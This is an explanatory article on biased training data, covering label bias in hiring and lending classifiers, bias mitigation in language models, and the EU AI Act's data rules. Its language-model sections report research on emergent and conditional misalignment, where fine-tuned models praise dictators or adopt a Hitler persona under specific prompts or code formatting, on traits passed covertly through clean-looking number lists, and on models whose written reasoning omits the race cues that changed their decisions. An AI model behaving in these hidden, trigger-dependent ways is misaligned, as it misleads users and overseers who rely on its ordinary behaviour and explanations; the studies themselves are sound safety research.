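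Another of their results covers any population and any type of classifier, but it needs two strong assumptions. The best classifier must stay the same when the data changes by up to a fraction ε, and β₊ and β₋ must differ by no more than ε. With ε = 0.05, group B can be very scarce, but its successes and failures must be missing at almost the same rate, which rules out a file that has lost two thirds of the group's successes and none of its failures.

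### Testing the assumptions

These theorems assume unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, measured how much data is enough in a simple case. Their software adds known faults to synthetic data, trains a classifier on the result and checks how often it agrees with the best rule on clean data. They made group B 20% of the population, set η to 40%, and deleted varying shares of group B's successes. They used a classifier with only seven parameters and trained it under equalized odds.

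The constrained classifier agreed with the best rule 84% of the time on average with 300 training examples, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. With 300 examples and 90% of group B's successes missing, agreement within group B was only about 64%. Even with 3,000 examples, ordinary training did better than constrained training when no more than 20% of the successes were missing. Adjusting thresholds after training gave similar results. Many employers have less data than this and use more complicated models, so the constraint might do them more harm than good if the bias is mild.

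Unequal base rates were a bigger problem. Akpinar and colleagues kept the 30,000 examples, deleted 40% of group B's successes, and changed group A so that the best rule accepted 80% of it but only 50% of group B. Agreement within group B fell to 42%. If the best rule accepts a share p of a group, its true positive rate there is

(1 − η)p / ((1 − η)p + η(1 − p))

With η = 0.4, this is 60% when p is 0.5 and 86% when p is 0.8. The best rule therefore violates equal opportunity even on complete data, so a classifier that must satisfy that condition can't recover the rule.

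Agreement also fell when labels were noisier in one group than in the other. This is weaker evidence against Blum and Stangl, because they had already shown that equalized odds cannot repair label bias and they recommend equal opportunity instead. Faulty features reduced agreement less. When Akpinar and colleagues set one feature to zero for some of group B, agreement mostly stayed above 95%, but it dropped to 64% when they did this for the whole group.

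They also used their software to show that an ordinary test on biased data can mislead. They deleted some examples from one group, then removed the correlation between group membership and the other features before training. In tests on the biased data, removing the correlation seemed to help more as the bias increased, but it made little difference on the clean data.

The least realistic assumption may be that the fault is unrelated to a person's features. Suppose that half of the 900 people in group B whom the best rule accepts have a degree, and the other half have long experience instead. In each half, 300 would succeed and 150 would fail. If the 400 missing successes are all 300 from the experienced half and 100 from the graduates, the totals are still 200 successes and 300 failures. But reweighting can't make up for the missing experienced people, because the data contain no successes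 among them to give more weight to.

Equal opportunity fails too. A rule that accepts the graduates and rejects the experienced people still satisfies equal opportunity, because it accepts 200 of group B's 300 recorded successes. Training selects this rule because it makes 150 fewer errors on the biased data than the best rule, but it would accept only 300 of the 900 people in group B who would actually succeed. Loan officers create this kind of gap in the data when they demand a higher income from one group, because all the missing outcomes belong to people with lower incomes.

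### Three histories of the same data

Even if every other assumption holds, someone has to decide what is wrong with the data. Suppose an employer's file covers 1,200 people from group B. Of the 500 with strong CVs, 200 (40%) succeeded, and of the 700 with weak CVs, 100 (14%) did. In group A, 67% of people with strong CVs and 33% of those with weak CVs succeeded. Overall, half of group A succeeded, compared with a quarter of group B. At least three different sequences of events could have produced group B's data.

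| What happened to group B's data | True success rate, strong CVs | True success rate, weak CVs | True base rate | Whom the best rule accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the successes are missing | 600 of 900 (67%) | 300 of 900 (33%) | 50% | People with strong CVs |
| Half of the successes are on record as failures | 400 of 500 (80%) | 200 of 700 (29%) | 50% | People with strong CVs |
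| Nothing, and the base rates really differ | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 700 (14%) | 25% | Nobody |

The file is identical in all three cases, so the employer cannot determine from the file alone which history is true. If the first history is true and the employer corrects nothing, the classifier rejects 900 people with strong CVs, of whom 600 would have succeeded. If the third is true and the employer triples the weight of group B's successes, the classifier accepts 500 people, of whom 300 fail. The file could also make group B look better than it is, as in the bias reversal described earlier, and then the employer should correct in the opposite direction.

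The first history makes group B look exactly like group A. This counts in its favour only for someone who already expects the groups to be alike, an assumption Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal". Someone who instead assumes "what you see is what you get" will choose the third history.

Kamiran and Calders describe two different reasons for correcting a classifier. In one scenario, different interviewers survey patients in different regions, and the interviewer around Eindhoven is quicker than the others to diagnose anxiety. Kamiran and Calders write that correcting for region makes sense if different labelling is a more likely explanation than a real difference between the patients. In another scenario, ethnicity predicts whether a borrower's family would help with repayments, which the bank can't observe. The labels are right and the base rates differ, but they still want to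 remove the difference because using ethnicity in this way is unlawful and, in their view, wrong. The same reweighting therefore corrects an error in the first case and gives up some accuracy for a moral or legal reason in the second.

Ceccon and colleagues propose a test for label bias that needs no outside data. They train a classifier and measure how well it ranks recorded successes above recorded failures, both within each group and between groups. A much worse result for the disadvantaged group is a warning sign, because false labels should make its successes and failures harder to separate. An employer can use the test to decide where to look. But the test would give the same score for all three histories, and thin credit files like those in Blattner and Nelson's study could produce the warning sign even when every label is correct.

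### Evidence from outside the data

Information from outside the file can settle the choice. The easiest to get is how people came to be in the file. If the employer's application system shows that 1,800 members of group B applied and only 1,200 have an outcome on record, the first history becomes much more likely. Someone who knows how the records were made may also know why the other 600 are missing and whether the reason was related to their features.

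A second source is an audit of the labels, in which independent assessors recheck a random sample of the recorded failures. If half of group B's successes were recorded as failures, then 300 of its 900 recorded failures are false, and a sample of 60 should include about 20 false ones. Under the other two histories, it should include none. For the survey around Eindhoven, two interviewers could question the same patients. The audit has to use a better measure than the original one, because assessors who share the first managers' prejudice will confirm the managers' mistakes.

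The most direct test is to accept some people at random. Suppose the employer hires 100 members of group B with strong CVs, whatever the classifier predicts. About 67 should succeed under the first history, 80 under the second and 40 under the third. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the trial would clearly distinguish the third history from the other two. It may not distinguish the first from the second, but the employer does not need it to, because both call for hiring people with strong CVs. If the third history is true, the employer will have made about 60 bad hires. A lender might limit its losses by approving at random only people just below its usual threshold, but it would then learn nothing about those further down.

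Without such a trial, developers often fill in the missing outcomes with predictions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a procedure that uses real outcomes for people the system accepted and predicted outcomes for everyone else, then measures fairness on the combined data. The paper recommends against measuring fairness on accepted people alone, because a system can accept similarly qualified people from each group and still be unfair to the other applicants. For example, if a bank measured the true positive rate only among people it accepted, the rate would be 100% for both groups, because every qualified person in the data was accepted. Including predicted outcomes avoids this problem, but any errors in the predictions about people the bank refused also affect the fairness measurement.

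Outside evidence can also test the assumption of equal base rates. Blum and Stangl cite research on crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at widely different rates. For those crimes, a correction that assumes equal base rates has some support. For repayment or job performance, the lender or employer would need comparable evidence about its own applicants.

More data from the same source does not correct label bias, as described earlier, and may even do harm. Ceccon and colleagues falsified a fifth of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels. In six of eight comparisons, leaving the group out of training gave a smaller gap in true positive rates than including it, although most of the differences were within the variation between runs. A developer who can afford either 10,000 more records or a careful check of 500 existing ones may do better to check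 the existing ones.

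## Language models trained on biased text

The faults in a language model's training text can't be described in a sentence or two, as the fault in an employer's hiring file can, because the text mixes scientific papers, recipes, court reports and racist jokes in quantities no one could read. Developers also train the model in stages. The first stage teaches it to imitate the text, and later stages, called post-training, change which of the things it has learned it tends to write. A language model's outputs can therefore differ more from its training data than a classifier's can.

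In the first round, called pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The penalty for each prediction is

−log P(next token | the text so far)

The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the true next token a probability of 50%, and 3.0 if it gave 5%. Errors on a racist post count as much as errors on an encyclopedia entry, so a model that does well has learned to write both. Whether the text is biased data depends on what it is used for, as it did with the bank's loan records. A collection might accurately represent what people write online and still be a poor guide to how an assistant should treat people.

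Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with words such as "We are". Nearly all the base models produced completions that favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained models did.

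Post-training can also reverse a bias. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white names, its 2024 model favoured Black names by 0.61 percentage points, and its 2026 model had no clear gap. Gao and colleagues attribute the changes to post-training, but they tested only finished models, so changes in the pretraining text may also have contributed.

### Where developers can intervene

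Suppose a base model tends to continue "The new neighbours are immigrants, so" with an insult. The developer can try to prevent this at several stages.

The earliest point at which developers can reduce bias is in the training text itself. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers use simple filters that remove a small amount of harmful text, such as pages from certain websites or pages with explicit profanity. Developers can also rewrite hateful passages while keeping the information in them. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method for rewriting a whole collection this way. The resulting models were much less toxic but wrote slightly worse, and stronger rewriting tended to weaken sarcasm and emotion.

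After pretraining, the developer can use supervised fine-tuning, which means collecting good continuations of the sentence about the neighbours and training the model to predict them. The penalty is the same as before, but the training set is a much smaller set of chosen answers. People can also compare two answers and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then trains the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simpler method that trains the language model, without a second model, to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

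Two further methods leave the trained model unchanged. The developer can add an instruction, such as "be respectful", to every request. The developer can also use activation steering, which changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. The average activations for toxic and harmless passages differ in a consistent direction, so software can shift them away from the toxic side as the model generates text.

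Developers usually combine several methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual material and personal data from the pretraining text. The developers then trained one copy of the model for ability and another for safety, and had the final model learn from both.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering, which seems the obvious first step, makes the later steps harder. They cite earlier research in which preference training bypassed a model's ability to write toxic text without removing it. They reasoned that if the ability survives anyway, a model that has clearly learned what toxicity is might be easier to control.

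The researchers pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion adjustable numbers, on a fixed amount of C4, a collection of cleaned web text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, raising its share of the training data from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. At each step, they trained two models from different random starting points. The amount of clean text stayed the same, so a lack of it can't explain the results. However, the models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion for those with none.

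Li and colleagues tested the models on 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. ToxiGen has harmless and hateful passages about 13 groups, including ethnic minorities and disabled people. Real Toxicity Prompts has unfinished sentences used to test whether a model will complete them offensively. An automatic scorer, the Perspective API, rated each answer's toxicity from 0 to 100. The table compares the clean model with the one trained with 10% 4chan text. "Loss" is the average prediction penalty on ordinary web text; lower is better.

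| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
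| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the models grew more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose to 20%. When steered, they grew less toxic as the share rose to 10% and more toxic beyond that, though they remained less toxic than the steered model trained without 4chan text.

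Strong steering increases the model's loss. At a loss of 2.62, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens, and at 3.23 the number rises to 25. Comparisons are fairer between treatments with similar losses, such as medium steering of the 4chan model (2.85) and strong steering of the clean model (2.88). Of these two, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). Its advantage in steering therefore depends partly on the test, and Li and colleagues picked the 10% model because it did best on ToxiGen. The results for DPO are stronger, since the score on Real Toxicity Prompts fell from 29.7 to 13.0 with almost no difference in loss. The gain from supervised fine-tuning was very small.

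Li and colleagues explain the effect geometrically. A model represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure the overlap, or entanglement, of concept i as

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of | vᵢ · vⱼ |

where each v is a concept's direction, with length 1. If the directions for toxicity and politics have an overlap of 0.8, then moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 8 units along the direction for politics, and the model's writing about politics suffers. In a tiny model with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn, patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others. The overlap dropped sharply when those patterns became more common.

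The evidence for Olmo-1B is less direct. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activations of each attention head, one of the model's small processing units. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text. That model also had more heads with very high accuracy, which matters more because steering acted only on the 30 most accurate heads. These results show that toxicity was easier to detect from the activations, but they don't measure how much its direction overlapped with those of other concepts.

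The models were very small by current standards, and Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the right share for their own models. They studied one kind of harm with one automatic scorer. A polite but plainly biased paragraph, such as one advising an employer not to interview immigrants, might get a low toxicity score. A test of deliberate attacks was inconclusive. With strong steering, attackers' prompts produced harmful text from the 4chan model in 38.5% of 200 attempts and from the clean model in 46%, a difference of 15 attempts that could be due to chance.

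### What filtering can remove

Filtering has worked well for keeping dangerous knowledge out of models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose developers removed text related to biological threats before pretraining. The models lacked the knowledge, and further training did not easily restore it. The paper contrasts this result with those of two groups, including Li and colleagues, who filtered out toxic or generally harmful text and found that the resulting models sometimes resisted certain attacks less well, even after safety training. Its explanation is that filtering works better against unwanted knowledge than unwanted behaviour. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words, but it can't easily work out a laboratory procedure from unrelated text.

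Stereotypes appear in novels, news reports and jokes that contain no banned words, so a filter for abuse will leave most of them in. The filter will also remove material that a model may need. Li and colleagues found that their models became steadily better at recognising toxic text as the share of training data from 4chan rose, which would matter to a company that wanted to moderate a forum.

Filtering can itself bias a dataset. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which filters disproportionately removed African American English. The dialect, which has its own consistent grammar, then made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections. The models that score answers during preference training were also about 4% less accurate on the dialect and often preferred other text.

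Filtering can still be worthwhile. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* found benefits from starting safety measures at the outset or a fifth of the way through pretraining, though the measures it studied include rewriting harmful text as well as deleting it. Developers have to compare models after post-training, because a filter that improves the base model may make post-training less effective.

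### Asking for the unwanted trait

Sometimes a developer can't remove bad examples from the fine-tuning data without losing something useful. Inoculation prompting deals with this by adding an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaving the instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated it with mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. They wanted a model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish, so they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example. When they left that line out after training, the model answered new questions in English and still often used capitals.

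Their explanation is that the added line makes the Spanish more probable and so lowers the penalty, which leaves little pressure on the model to change how it writes in general. For example, if the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.1% after an English question, the penalty is 6.9. If the added line raises the probability to 50%, the penalty falls to 0.7. The method works only if the instruction describes the trait. When Tan and colleagues used irrelevant instructions of similar length and style, the unwanted behaviour remained.

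They also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one bad behavior makes it behave badly elsewhere. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may start to praise dictators. A training prompt describing the model as malicious almost eliminated the bad behavior elsewhere, though the model still wrote insecure code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, studied a case closer to that of a prejudiced hiring file. They fine-tuned a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a 3 or 4 and every other review had a 2 or less. They tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to rely on mentions of ambiance, which lowered its accuracy. When the training prompts told the model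 to rate reviews that mentioned ambiance higher, the best version recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named a different topic, such as food, did much worse.

Another experiment used a model trained on 24,000 Reddit replies that were persuasive but abusive. With four of the five inoculation prompts, the model's replies were less abusive and slightly more persuasive than with a safety instruction added only at the time of use. The fifth prompt, an instruction to write a reply that would trigger a moderation system, did not work.

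The effect depends heavily on the prompt's wording. In a third experiment, on flattery, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" greatly weakened it. Wichers and colleagues suggest first trying each prompt on the untrained model and choosing the one that best produces the bad behaviour. In four of five cases, how strongly a prompt produced that behaviour correlated with its later success at 0.57 to 0.90. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that inoculation suppresses other traits in the same examples more strongly if the penalty covers the prompt as well as the answer.

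An employer could in principle fine-tune a model on old interview ratings with a note that the managers marked women down, then leave out the note when using the model. But the employer would need to know that the managers had done this, just as it would to apply the corrections for classifiers.

Later experiments found that a model may still show the trait under some prompts after inoculation. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. When asked its name with the formatting used in those answers, the model said "Hitler" 31% of the time. After inoculation, most of the models rarely or never did so in ordinary use, but they did so nearly every time when the inoculation prompt was present. Some also did so when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".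 The results varied greatly between training runs.

The problem was smaller when a model learned from its own answers. In an experiment with false answers to trivia questions, with the inoculation prompt present, GPT-4.1 gave harmful replies to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after learning from its own answers, compared with 21.6% after learning from another model's. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses the inoculation prompt only on examples that contain the unwanted trait, to try to narrow the set of triggers. The clean examples get varied prompts, some of which ask for the opposite of that trait.

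Diluting bad data can hide its effects in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were harmful, but the rate rose to 22.3% when they asked it to format its answers as code. In a separate test, they trained on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 good examples, which reduced the rate with code formatting to 0.41%. More good training helped, but the usual test questions would not have revealed the remaining problem.

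### Prejudice behind polite answers

The best-known evidence that post-training can hide a bias comes from a study of dialect, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). Without mentioning race, the researchers gave 12 versions of five models short texts in African American English and in standard American English. In one set, the two texts in each pair had the same meaning. The researchers measured which adjectives, jobs and verdicts the models associated with each writer.

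The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote standard English. When the crime was murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or mistakes could not explain the results.

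Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. They scored the adjectives that each model linked most strongly with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the question named the group, the average was 0.22 for GPT-3 and 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When the writer's dialect was the only clue to race, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers think human feedback did not significantly change the dialect score because common preference datasets contain no examples that teach equal treatment of dialects.

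Newer models show the same pattern. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026. Every model was less likely to rate a writer as hireable when the text was in African American English, by an average of 31 percentage points. But when only the name changed, every model rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3 points, and people with Arab names by 8 points. Törnberg suggests that developers concentrated on names because auditors can easily test them, and overcorrected.

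The dialect result comes from only 15 pairs of short introductions, and some of the gap might reflect a view about what style suits a job application, though an applicant who lost an interview because of it would still be harmed. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) also found hidden associations with stereotypes about upbringing in three older models whose post-training probably discouraged openly racist language. It is unclear whether the models released since GPT-5 still penalise the dialect.

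The bias a model shows also depends on how the question is posed. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bai and colleagues in which models that passed explicit tests of bias still relied on stereotypes when comparing two candidates. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports more dialect bias when models judge two versions of a message together than when they judge them separately. But comparison does not always produce bias, since the newer models Vohra and Ravikiran tested ranked candidates with different names without a reliable difference between groups.

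Bias can also return when a prompt becomes more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés with different names and one of four instructions not to discriminate. The instructions worked in a simple prompt. When they added details from Meta's careers page, the gap in Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Removing every phrase about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

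The gap disappeared when Karvonen and Marks asked these commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering, but it came back when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations did not help detect the gap. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and none of its written reasoning mentioned either.

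Activation steering worked better than instructions. For each layer of a model, Karvonen and Marks found the direction u that separates, for example, texts about Black and white people, and the midpoint b between the two groups along it. They then replaced each activation v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose texts about Black people average 3 along this direction and texts about white people average −1, so the midpoint is 1. A résumé at 3 and one at −1 would both move to 1, and the rest of their activations would stay the same. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and sex at every layer. In the four open models they treated, gaps usually fell below 1 point and always fell below 2.5. The method also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

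This method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which an employer who rents a commercial model does not have. Someone must also choose which traits to neutralise. Vohra and Ravikiran's later null result for names is encouraging, but they used different models and prompts, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

### Clean data that passes on a trait

A model can also acquire a trait from data that shows no sign of it to a reader. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers. Then they fine-tune a second copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of these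 lists, without the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student then names the cat as its favourite animal far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

The instruction apparently changes which digits the teacher tends to choose. Nief and colleagues think the student sometimes learns to match these digits by moving towards the teacher's whole state, including its preference for cats. They cite research in which the effect disappeared when training ignored the positions where the teacher and student would have predicted different digits.

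The method of fine-tuning matters. A common and cheap one, called LoRA, leaves the model's original numbers alone and learns a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

W₀ is a large table of the model's numbers, and B and A are two thin tables. α sets the size of the correction, and the rank, r, is the number of columns in B. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, a correction of rank 8 has about 66,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Nief and colleagues found that the trait transferred best at intermediate ranks, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It was weaker at lower and higher ranks, and disappeared when they adjusted all the numbers.

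The prompt also matters. One student model mentioned wolves in 9% of answers before training. After training at rank 32, it mentioned them in 50% of answers when the test used the same standard opening instruction as the training, but in only 13% when the test had no opening instruction. The effect appeared in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1.

Nief and colleagues conclude that this is a fragile way for traits to spread. That seems right for the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were fine-tuned through an OpenAI service whose workings are not disclosed. Nief and colleagues tested tastes in animals, trees and bands, so their results do not show how easily a prejudice would spread. Because inspecting a fine-tuning file is not always enough to detect a trait, a developer who uses text from another model should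 also find out which model wrote it and under what instructions. Tan and colleagues found early signs that inoculation prompting can block the transfer, but a developer would first have to suspect which trait the numbers might transfer.

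## Whether data can be representative, complete and free of errors

Reading a fine-tuning file does not always reveal what a model will learn from it, but lawmakers still set standards for data. The main example is Article 10 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which covers "high-risk" AI systems, including those that sort job applicants, judge creditworthiness or work inside medical devices. The first draft required data to have no errors or gaps, which could not be guaranteed for any large dataset about people. The final version is looser but does not define its main terms.

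### How the wording changed

The European Commission's draft of the law, proposed in April 2021, required the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association for technology companies, replied in August that this would be "almost impossible to achieve in practice". It argued that what counts as representative depends on the use and keeps changing, and that the customer can often judge it better than the developer. It also pointed out that developers sometimes deliberately train a system on faulty data so that it can cope with such data later.

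In October 2021, ten trade and policy groups called complete and error-free data "an impossible standard" in their *Joint Letter on the European Commission's Proposal for an AI Act*. They wanted the law to require "best efforts" or compliance with "industry standards" instead. Some researchers agreed. *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act* (Liza, 2022) quotes a paper by Fiazza on medical robots, whose data would have to account for rare diseases and unusual anatomy. Commenting on the draft Act's demands, Fiazza wrote that "it is not presently known how to fulfill the bill".

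The qualification "to the best extent possible" first appeared in January 2022, when France chaired the Council of the European Union, where the governments of the member states negotiate. The French negotiators added it in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) and explained that datasets "can never be completely free of errors". This is the trade groups' argument, but governments had also sent in comments, and the document gives no source for the idea.

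The Council's text still required data to be representative without qualification. The European Parliament softened that word in the amendments it adopted on 14 June 2023. *Preparing for the EU AI Act Data Governance*, a guide by the law firm Baker Botts, quotes the amended draft. The final text combines the two versions.

| Version | Representative | Errors | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | "representative" | "free of errors" | "complete" |
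| Council, 2022 | "representative" | free of errors "to the best extent possible" | complete "to the best extent possible" |
| Parliament, 2023 | "sufficiently representative" | "appropriately vetted for errors" | as complete as possible |
| Final law, 2024 | "sufficiently representative" | free of errors "to the best extent possible" | complete "to the best extent possible", given the intended purpose |

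The trade groups got most of what they wanted, but the final wording, "to the best extent possible", may require more than "best efforts". Compliance with a best-efforts rule would depend on how hard a company had tried. Under the final wording, a company that tried hard could still fall short if a richer or more careful one might have found more of the errors.

### What providers must do, and when

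Most of the duties fall on providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. Under the current text, reproduced in *Article 10 Data and Data Governance*, a provider's data practices must cover how it designed the system, where the data came from, and how it labelled and cleaned the data. The provider must also state what it assumes the data measures, assess whether it has enough suitable data, and identify any gaps that would prevent it from complying with the law.

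The provider must also examine the data for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" them. The Council's 2022 list included the examination but not these measures. So legislators added an explicit duty to act on bias even as they relaxed the requirement for flawless data.

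The law singles out feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later data, as happens with a bank's lending decisions. The explanatory text in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 67* warns that biases in historical data can grow this way. But Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, argues that Article 10 mainly aims to prevent bias before the system is used and offers little help with bias that emerges later. A sound model could become unreliable if a hospital started using portable X-ray scanners for all its patients, even if the training data stayed the same.

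A company that builds a hiring tool on a supplier's language model can document the examples it used for fine-tuning, but it usually can't inspect the text the supplier used to train the original model.

Technical standards are meant to clarify these duties. The law presumes that a provider complies if it follows an official European standard, so the standards will largely determine what "sufficiently representative" means in practice. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, have been drafting one standard on dataset quality and another on managing bias. DIGITALEUROPE predicted in 2021 that several of the act's requirements would be extremely hard to turn into concrete standards, and the work has run late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gives the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

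The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products such as medical devices. A company that starts selling a system before the relevant date can generally keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. Some systems trained on poorly documented data may therefore remain in use for years.

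### Representative of whom?

Article 10 requires data to have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, so a provider cannot judge a dataset by whether it looks diverse in general. But the article does not specify exactly who those people are. A company might sell the same hiring model to a hospital in Vienna and a software firm in Lisbon, whose applicants differ in age, training and language. Data that represents one employer's applicants well could represent the other's badly, and the company may not know who its next customer will be.

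Somebody also has to choose the traits on which the data should match the population. Data can match on each trait separately and still leave out whole groups. For example, a dataset of 1,000 people can be half women and half over 40, yet contain no women over 40. Adding region, education, disability and first language creates many more combinations, and the law does not list which ones matter.

Training data may also be out of date by the time a model is used. A bank that makes three-year loans has to wait three years to learn whether a borrower repaid in full. If it trains a model in December 2027, its newest complete records will describe people who borrowed in December 2024, and it may use the model until 2030. Interest rates, jobs and the mix of applicants can change in that time. The bank can check whether recent applicants resemble the older ones, but it cannot sample people who have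 not applied yet.

### How many people are enough?

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate how often a system accepts members of some subgroup, to within 3 percentage points either way at the usual 95% level of confidence. The number of people required is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the true rate and e is the margin of error. The number is largest when p is 50%, which gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0009, or about 1,070 people. Halving the margin would take four times as many. Estimating a true positive rate requires 1,070 qualified people, so if only a quarter of the subgroup is qualified, the auditor needs about 4,300 members.

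Five yes-or-no traits, such as sex, disability and being over 40, make 2⁵ = 32 subgroups. If every subgroup is the same size, the auditor needs about 34,000 people to have 1,070 in each. Ten traits make 1,024 subgroups and would require about 1.1 million people. Real subgroups vary greatly in size, and a random sample contains few members of the small ones.

| Subgroup's share of the population | Random sample expected to contain 1,070 members |
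|---|---|
| 10% | 10,700 |
| 1% | 107,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.07 million |

No employer will get a million comparable applications for one kind of job. An auditor could recruit members of a small subgroup directly, perhaps through a patients' association, and would need far fewer people. But those who join an association and agree to take part may differ from the rest of the subgroup.

These figures apply to measuring what a system does. Training may need fewer people from each subgroup, since Ceccon and colleagues found that removing most of a group from the training data often made little difference.

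Liza argues that nobody can calculate in advance how much training data is enough. Developers use rules of thumb, such as some multiple of the number of features, but no theory supports an exact figure for the large neural networks that many AI systems use. According to older theory, a model with more adjustable parameters than training examples should memorise the examples and do badly on new ones. Large networks often do well anyway, and researchers do not fully understand why. Liza concludes that a regulator cannot check a company's claim that it has the right amount of data or that its data is complete.

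The first part of this argument is more convincing than its conclusion. A developer can train a model on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it, and see whether the error rate for each group is still falling. If the rates have levelled off, more records of the same kind will probably add little. A regulator could examine these results, though they would not show how the model will perform on people unlike those in the data.

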